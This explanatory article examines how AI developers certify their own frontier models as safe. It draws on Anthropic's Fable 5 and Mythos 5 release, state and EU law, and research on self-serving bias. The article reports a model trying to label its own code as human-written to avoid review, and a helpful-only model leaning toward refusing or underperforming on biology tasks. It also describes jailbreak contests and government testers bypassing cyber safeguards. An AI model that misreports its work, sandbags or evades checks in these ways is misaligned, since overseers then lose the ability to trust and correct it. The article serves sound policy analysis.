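# When developers certify the safety of their own AI systems

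## How does a developer certify that its own AI system is safe?

A safety determination is a decision that an AI system's risks are acceptable for a stated use or release, together with the reasons for it. In self-certification, the company that built the system makes this decision itself. This is usual for the most capable AI systems, the general-purpose models of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic published the first version of its rules for such decisions in September 2023, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), and other developers soon wrote their own. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since imposed duties on companies that self-certify, but mostly leave the decision with them.

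The public learns most of what it knows about these decisions from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, its safeguards and the developer's conclusions about risk. Even when both documents are complete and candid, the conclusion can be wrong. If a developer decides that an unsafe system is safe, that mistake is called a false clearance. The opposite mistake, holding back a harmless model, loses the developer sales, whereas a false clearance can harm people who may never have used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic.

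### Who does the assessing

A developer, a customer or an independent third party can assess an AI system, and each wants to know different things. The developer has the most access to the model and to the staff who trained it, but also a commercial interest in the result. A customer wants to know whether the product will do a particular job. Before launching its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic let some customers run their own trials. The payments company Stripe used it on a codebase of 50 million lines, and the trading firm IMC tested it on trading analysis. Such trials help a customer decide whether to buy the product, but they don't show whether a stranger could use the model to help design a pathogen.

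An outside examiner is a person or organization, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's systems or audits its practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a thorough audit, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something material only at the highest level. They write that most outside assessments today rely on public information, and that a developer that grants private access can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

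The terms on which an examiner works matter. In an embedded assessment, the examiners work inside the developer with access like that of employees. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government approves to check AI systems or developers against set criteria. An arrangement in which the developer pays for its own examination is called issuer-pays, a term from the credit rating business. It encourages rating shopping, which means asking several raters for an opinion and using only the most favourable. A company can also try internal separation, giving the staff who judge safety a reporting line, budget and authority separate from those of the staff who gain from a release. A developer that collects outside examiners' findings and then decides alone is still certifying itself.

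### One determination, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software, with some of those safeguards turned off. The main record of the safety determination is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models.

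A developer starts by listing specific harms, because nobody can test a model for harm in general. Anthropic keeps its list in two safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to meet California's law. The list includes help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and misaligned systems, meaning systems that act on aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic drew up the list itself, though outsiders can read it and object.

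Each entry then needs a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has to do more. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2, if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such a weapon, even for a well-funded team. It crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic checks for such a speedup by looking for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed either threshold, because neither is defined by a test score.

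Anthropic also controls the wording of its thresholds. It revised the novel-weapons threshold on May 26, two weeks before the release, saying the change was meant to track the threat better. Another revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. The company published a marked-up copy of the May revision, which shows outsiders which words changed but not whether early results from the new model influenced the change.

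The developer then tests the model. The hard part is elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. If the model refuses a question or lacks the right tools, a test may understate its abilities, which could lead the developer to certify an unsafe model as safe. Anthropic ran many of its trials with human participants on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and gave participants web search and research tools.

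The trial most relevant to novel weapons used a harmless substitute task. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Independent graders ranked two of the three generalist teams above every specialist team, and estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic read the results as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may well have, but there were only six teams, and the time saving is the graders' estimate because no team worked without the model. Another task, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones, had a larger human comparison group. The biotechnology firm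 Dyno Therapeutics had already given it to 57 people, and Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human score for prediction.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose about such tests, including the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, what result would have overturned the conclusion, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. McCaslin and colleagues observe that model reports frequently omit basic details of method. Anthropic disclosed a fair amount of the listed information. For the RNA task it gave the time limit, the computing tools, the number of attempts (eight) and the scoring measures. It also disclosed two weaknesses in its elicitation: it had not directly compared the helpful-only version with the final model, and the helpful-only version showed some tendency to consider refusing,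 or underperforming, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic thought neither was likely to matter much, but a reader without access to the helpful-only version cannot check that.

Anthropic's standard tests could no longer show that Mythos 5 fell short of the danger level for automated AI research, because the model beat the top human thresholds on all but one task. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience instead. They had used the model heavily before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. As evidence, the company published examples from a sample of 886 everyday uses, including one in which the model tried to label its own code as a human's work to avoid a second review. Anthropic also cited the trend in a composite capability score and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It has published only part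 of the internal measures, for competitive reasons.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave an outside opinion on this threshold. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. After considering a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic called this consistent with its own determination, which is fair, though METR's opinion is much weaker than independent confirmation.

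People decide whether test results cross a threshold. At Anthropic, subject specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The decision on novel weapons was close. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The rice exercise was evidence that the model had crossed it, as were reports from expert testers, several of whom said the model supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. The evidence against was that the model rarely came up with approaches that reviewers found new, and that it went ahead with plans in which it had detected flaws.

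Anthropic gave two further reasons for discounting the strong results: models tend to do better on well-defined tests than at real work, and getting the best science out of a model takes both scientific expertise and expertise with models. The second reason is open to question, because CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both kinds of expertise. Anthropic also had no means of validating the designs experimentally before launch.

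The developer then judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Fable 5 depends heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers in Fable's place. Anthropic applied this safeguard to most biology and chemistry requests, as well as to hacking, even though it had judged that Fable did not cross the CB-2 threshold. That close judgment therefore affected the model's protections less than it would have if the threshold alone had determined them.

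The evidence on the hacking safeguards was mixed. Participants in a public contest spent on the order of 1,000 hours making about 100,000 attempts to bypass them, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most of the forbidden tasks at once. Anthropic cited those hours at launch, but according to the system card, the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar defences rather than Fable 5. In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded, but participants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, as a determined attacker might.

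The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get single answers to offensive hacking questions. In about two more days, they extended the method to some multi-step attacks, though not reliably to complete ones. Anthropic had written that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute cautioned against using its speed to measure robustness, because it had limited time and was still adapting its methods. Its testing was unfinished when Anthropic released the model.

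Anthropic made the decision to release Fable and announced that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". It wrote that its priority had been to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too much. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It also thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. A fuller analysis was to follow in a Risk Report, a separate document covering all the company's models. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Any such review of the new analysis would come after the model's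 public release.

The system card was released with the model. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) reported that Jonathon Ready had found a disclosure in its 319 pages that Anthropic had added measures to make the model less effective for people building rival frontier models. By June 11 Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that such requests go to an Opus model, with a notice to the user in its apps. On June 25 it corrected the card's opening summary, which had given the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". Readers can catch a questionable policy or an inconsistency, but they cannot rerun the biology trials.

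Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, carried out a more disruptive check. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12, three days after the release, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

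The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit, and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Most of the detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic. Still, the bypass is poor evidence of a false clearance, because the company had said from the start that some jailbreaks would succeed, and this one seems to have provided little that weaker models did not already provide. Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access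 to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

### Where the law accepts the developer's word

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. The most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report, in practice often the system card, that summarises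 their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

Nobody has to check the determination before release. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the over-$500 million group. The rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a determination that meets both conditions does not break the rule even if it turns out to be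 wrong.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is largely similar and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has already opened registration for them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but they do not need its approval before a release. If a developer makes a false statement or fails to file a report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an outside audit, though Illinois will require one for large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

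The European Union's AI Act follows the model of product safety law, in which a manufacturer must show that goods meet set requirements before selling them. The Act requires a procedure called a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, which it mostly defines by their use, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people's credit. Under the route called internal control, the provider (usually the developer) checks its own quality management against the Act, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most of the listed uses, enters the system in an EU database. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years in case the authorities ask for it, but no outsider has to review it before the system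 goes on sale.

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation, can demand further evidence or tests, and issues a certificate valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. It also audits the provider periodically. For most uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit and policing, the provider follows internal control without a notified body. For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the official European standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body.

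These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once they apply, providers on either route must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. A provider that declares conformity for a nonconforming system will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for giving false or misleading information to a notified body or an authority can reach €7.5 million or 1%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 3% ceiling is €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

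A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 does not go through either route just because it is put on the market. It falls under a separate chapter of the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The European Commission can demand information and run its own evaluations of such a model, but the developer does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

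## Why might a developer's determination be too favourable?

A developer can wrongly judge its system safe without anyone lying. It may profit from a release whose risks fall mostly on other people, and its staff may interpret unclear results optimistically. The company also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and watches its rivals' launches. All of this favours release, which matters most in close cases, such as Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5 and novel weapons.

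### Private gains and shared harms

Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model. Let B be the company's gain from the release, and p the probability that the release leads to a serious accident. If the accident happens, the company loses customers, its shares fall, and it may have to compensate victims. A company that cares only about its own money will release the model if

B > p × (the company's own loss).

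The same rule with everyone's loss, including the company's, is

B > p × (everyone's loss).

Suppose the gain is $200 million, the company's own loss is $5 billion and everyone's loss is $100 billion. The company's rule allows a release whenever p is below 4%, while the rule that counts everyone's loss allows it only when p is below 0.2%. If p is 1% and the company estimates this correctly, it expects to gain $200 million and lose $50 million, so it goes ahead, although the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion.

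The second rule leaves out the benefits of a release to other people. If the model is worth $1 billion to the company and its users together, the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 1%, which is still well below 4%. The company's rule is too lax when the company's share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm. It can also be too strict. A free chatbot might help millions of people with medical questions and earn almost nothing from them, while one embarrassing answer could seriously harm the company. For catastrophes, the rule will usually be too lax, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people it harms. Legal liability can bring the company's loss closer to the total loss, and managers who care about strangers will be more cautious than the first rule implies.

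Developers can most easily overlook people who never use their product. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed how companies audited their own algorithms and concluded that internal audits tend to put the concerns of regulators and customers first, mainly to reduce legal risk. For example, a company that sells policing software attends to the police who use it, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something different. Brundage and colleagues point out that those affected bear the risks of frontier AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise or contest them.

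### Reading ambiguous evidence

The company also has to estimate p, often from evidence that reasonable people could read either way. People tend to read such evidence in their own favour, usually without noticing, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a 1993 experiment by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues, summarised in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018). The researchers gave 160 students the same case file for a mock lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000, and randomly made each student plaintiff or defendant. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge would award, with a small reward for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted $38,953 on average, and defendants predicted $24,426. When estimating what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement,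 plaintiffs averaged $37,028 and defendants $19,318. The judge who had read the file awarded $30,560.

In a 1995 bargaining experiment, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some students learned their role before reading the case file and others learned it afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles first settled less often. This fits the conclusion of *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias arises because people weigh the facts differently once they know which side they are on. The 1995 experiment may have overstated the effect, though. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They considered the replication successful, but their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect on settlements.

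The bias in predictions has appeared in other settings. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned roles to 391 law students, who argued a real insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Over 50% of the students on the government's side predicted that the government would win, compared with less than 20% of their opponents. Most students had held their role for 40 minutes or less. In some classes, half the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect.

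Professional auditors are a closer comparison to a developer's safety staff, because their job is to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five cases that the accounting rules left unclear. Half the auditors imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and they approved its accounts 29% of the time. The other half imagined working for an outside investor and approved the accounts 21% of the time. This difference is modest, and the difference in how favourably the two groups valued the disputed items fell just short of statistical significance. But the auditors had reason to be on guard against bias, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

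A second experiment in the same paper tested whether paying for accuracy would remove the bias. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the estimate from eight finance and accounting professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, also gave estimates that favoured their clients. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet that they had come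 within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% had.

These results suggest that a safety researcher with a fixed salary and no shares could still lean towards the company's preferred answer and sincerely believe it. They don't measure the size of the effect in AI development, where people spend months on the evidence and often choose the work because they worry about the dangers. The auditors who worked for the investor were stricter, so safety staff who think of the public as their client may lean towards caution.

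A determination can be biased even if every statement in it is true. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) write in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that people who cannot ignore unwelcome evidence often subject it to extra scrutiny. A developer might give correct reasons why a high score on a weapons test overstates what the model can do in a real laboratory, but the determination would still be too favourable if nobody had looked as hard for reasons why a low score understates it. Moore and colleagues also suggest that people approve someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves, which would be a concern where an executive signs off a colleague's draft. The auditor experiment did not support this, since auditors who first worked out their own valuation were no stricter than the rest.

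Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that disputants who learned of it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Having them list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Among 98 business students arguing the motorcycle case, this cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%, and the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) found that the same exercise reduced bias in 468 law students' predictions but not in their views of a fair settlement. They also cite a study in which it failed with practising lawyers on real cases, perhaps because the lawyers had more at stake. A developer could easily add such a list to every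 determination, but it would be unwise to count on the effect seen among the business students.

### Choosing the tests and when to stop

The auditors in these experiments received their evidence from someone else. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted. If several examiners were available, a developer could also choose the one likely to give the most favourable rating (rating shopping).

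An accurate test can still measure the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues note that internal auditors sometimes concentrate on what they can easily measure and fix. Critics said that Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue did this by examining the fairness of their algorithms while giving less attention to harder questions such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked. For a frontier model, a multiple-choice biology test is much easier to run than a trial in which people attempt months of laboratory work, but it is much less informative about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

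The choice of when to stop is less visible, and its effect depends on the test. In a test of dangerous abilities, more elicitation can reveal an ability that earlier attempts missed but cannot disprove one already demonstrated, so the developer gets the most reassuring answer by stopping early. Because elicitation has no natural end, the developer can nearly always give a sensible reason for stopping.

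A developer may benefit from repeating a test of its safeguards. Suppose a test passes 10% of unsafe models by mistake. When a model fails, the developer makes a change that doesn't fix the real problem and runs the test again. If the developer allows three attempts and stops at the first pass, an unsafe model has a 27% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), assuming the errors in the three tests are independent. Repairing and retesting is good engineering when the repair works, but a reader who sees only the final pass cannot tell whether it did. This is a reason for developers to publish the failed attempts too.

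Under the incentive model, developers will also stop testing too soon. The company in the earlier example stands to lose $5 billion in an accident that would cost everyone $100 billion. If p is 1% and another month of testing would catch the danger half the time, that month would save the company an expected $25 million and everyone $500 million. If the delay costs the company $50 million in sales, the company does better by stopping, even though more testing would prevent expected harm worth ten times the lost sales.

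### Writing and interpreting the thresholds

Auditors apply accounting rules that other people wrote, and self-serving bias can affect their judgments most where those rules are unclear. An AI developer writes and interprets its own rules and can amend them, and thresholds like Anthropic's leave much to judgment.

Small concessions can also accumulate. Moore and colleagues (2006) hypothesize about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. An auditor first allows a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor overlooks it, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, because objecting would mean admitting two years of mistakes, and by the fourth both sides are covering up. Something similar could happen with a series of AI models, without any cover-up. A developer that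 has ruled one model just short of a threshold may be tempted to judge the next by how much it differs from that one. Each difference may be small even as the models cross the threshold.

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. They wrote the early ones before anyone knew what the models would be able to do, and a poor threshold can hold back a harmless model or let through a dangerous one. But if test results are already coming in, as they may have been when Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May, the people choosing the new wording may know which version the model would pass. A developer could avoid the suspicion that it chose the wording to suit the model by judging each model against the wording in force when its testing began.

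### Rivals and the release date

In the release rule, the gain from releasing immediately, B, depends on what competitors are doing. A company with no close rival loses a month's sales if it delays for a month. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, the company could permanently lose customers during the same delay. Suppose this raises B from $200 million to $400 million. The highest risk the company will accept under the rule then doubles from 4% to 8%, although the model has not changed.

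A developer may also argue that holding back would prevent little harm if a rival will soon release something just as dangerous. This argument is sometimes sound. Anthropic used a version of it when it objected to the export controls on Fable 5. But if several companies reason this way, they may all release, without any of them attributing the harm to its own decision.

Even when every developer is careful, more competitors make it more likely that at least one will clear an unsafe model. If five developers hold similar unsafe models and each has a 10% chance of clearing its model by mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 41%, assuming independent errors. The public's safety therefore depends on the judgment of the most optimistic developer.

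Kalkar and colleagues write that AI companies race each other to market and have long treated safety measures as an obstacle to release. They also cite reports that developers have demanded extremely fast work from outside evaluators. This is evidence of general time pressure, but showing that a rival's launch changed a particular determination would require internal records of the release schedule, which companies rarely publish.

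### How often is a cleared system unsafe?

The effect of leniency depends on how many unsafe systems come up for a decision. Let u be the share of systems that are unsafe, f the share of unsafe systems that the examiner clears, and s the share of safe systems that the examiner clears. The examiner may be the developer itself. The chance that a cleared system is unsafe is

u × f / [u × f + (1 − u) × s].

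Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. A careful examiner clears 95% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, or 855 and 10, so about 1.2% of the cleared systems are unsafe. A lenient examiner clears 99% of the safe systems and 60% of the unsafe ones, or 891 and 60, so about 6.3% of the cleared systems are unsafe. The public gets 36 more safe systems from the lenient examiner, but also 50 more unsafe ones. The lenient examiner's approval is still some evidence of safety, since 10% of all the systems were unsafe to begin with, but the systems it clears are more than five times as likely to be unsafe as those the careful examiner clears.

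An outsider would struggle to tell these two examiners apart, because one clears 86.5% of systems, the other clears 95.1%, and most of the systems either one clears are safe. Retesting also raises the share of cleared systems that are unsafe, from 1.2% to about 2.9% if the careful examiner allows three attempts and the errors are independent.

The share of unsafe systems may also grow as models become more capable. If 30% of systems were unsafe, about 4% of the careful examiner's approvals and about 21% of the lenient examiner's would be wrong, even if both examiners worked exactly as before. A developer's good record with weaker models is therefore limited evidence that its determinations on stronger ones will be correct.

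### What the developer knows and stands to lose

There is a serious case for leaving the decision with the developer, whose staff trained the model, have seen it fail, and can examine parts of it that no outsider can. Moore and colleagues, who criticize conflicts of interest, acknowledge in the 2006 article that the people with a stake in a question often know the most about it. Accounting firms used to defend their consulting work for audit clients on these grounds, saying it helped them understand complicated books. Brundage and colleagues add that many details relevant to an AI system's safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

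The developer's knowledge can outweigh considerable bias. Suppose, for the same 1,000 systems, that an impartial outsider with poor access clears 80% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. Then 4% of the cleared systems are unsafe. Suppose also that the developer's experts clear 95% of the safe systems, and that bias triples the share of unsafe systems they clear from 5% to 15%. Then about 1.7% of the systems they clear are unsafe. In this example, the biased experts judge better than the outsider and hold back fewer safe systems. An impartial examiner with the developer's access would do better than either, but outside evaluators have often lacked the money, staff and information to do such an examination.

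A developer also has a reputation to protect. If a model keeps writing faulty code, customers notice within days, know whose model it is and can switch to a competitor. Reputation therefore gives the developer a good incentive to prevent failures like this, which are frequent, easy to trace and harmful to paying customers.

Reputation works badly as a safeguard against rare harms. If a careful developer runs a 0.1% risk of disaster with each release and a careless one runs a 1% risk, then after 20 releases the careful developer has a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82% chance. Customers can therefore learn very little from a clean record, and they have little reason to pay the careful developer more. If the disaster does happen, the careless developer's reputation suffers only after the harm is done.

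Reputation also fails to discourage carelessness when nobody can trace the harm. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen might use several models along with published papers, and investigators might never learn which model mattered. Even a traceable accident could damage trust in the whole industry, in which case the careless company's rivals would suffer part of the damage.

Accounting firms had strong reasons to protect their reputations, since clients were paying for a trustworthy opinion. Arthur Andersen nevertheless audited Waste Management, Enron and WorldCom, all of which had to correct their profits by hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant and uncertain threat to a firm's reputation can offset the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They also point out that a firm's interests can differ from an individual auditor's, whose career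 may depend on a single client. A manager at an AI company may also get credit for a launch this year and have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers any harm it caused.

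## How reliable have AI developers' own safety determinations been?

No AI developer publishes a record of its safety determinations and their outcomes, so outsiders have to judge from individual cases, most of them from 2026. In some, a company changed its rules or argued over what they required. In others, a system caused trouble after the company had judged its precautions adequate, or testing for dangerous abilities created a danger. In a few, a company held back a model to its own disadvantage.

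### Changed and disputed rules

A finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if the developer acts on it. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and, separately, a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It also sets goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and must publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

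Anthropic explained the change partly by the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An executive also cited competition, telling TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

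The old policy worked while the safeguards were manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it says it has applied such protections even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. But it withdrew its pause commitment before reaching the levels at which keeping that commitment might have meant stopping work while rivals continued. A promise is a weak guarantee if a company can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep, even if the company's reasons are honest and sensible.

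Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but his account is rare testimony from inside a developer about a pressure that can only be inferred from the experiments on auditors and law students. It also supports the new policy, because staff can more easily admit that a model has crossed a threshold if the admission doesn't force a pause. Anthropic's candour in June about how close Mythos 5 came to the novel-weapons threshold fits this argument.

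The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Gallagher objects that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. If Gallagher is right, the law holds Anthropic to the vaguer of its two frameworks.

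Around the same time, OpenAI got into a dispute about what its own framework required. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and that it was activating the associated safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and applied the rating as a precaution. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced features, and OpenAI called them "our most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

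Those measures mostly guard against people misusing the model. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards, contrary to its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

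OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous at all. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe to release. But even on OpenAI's reading of the rule, the decision depended on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. OpenAI also published its clarification of the rule in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose release relied on it.

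Even with a numerical threshold, a developer can make such arguments if it decides which models the threshold covers. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

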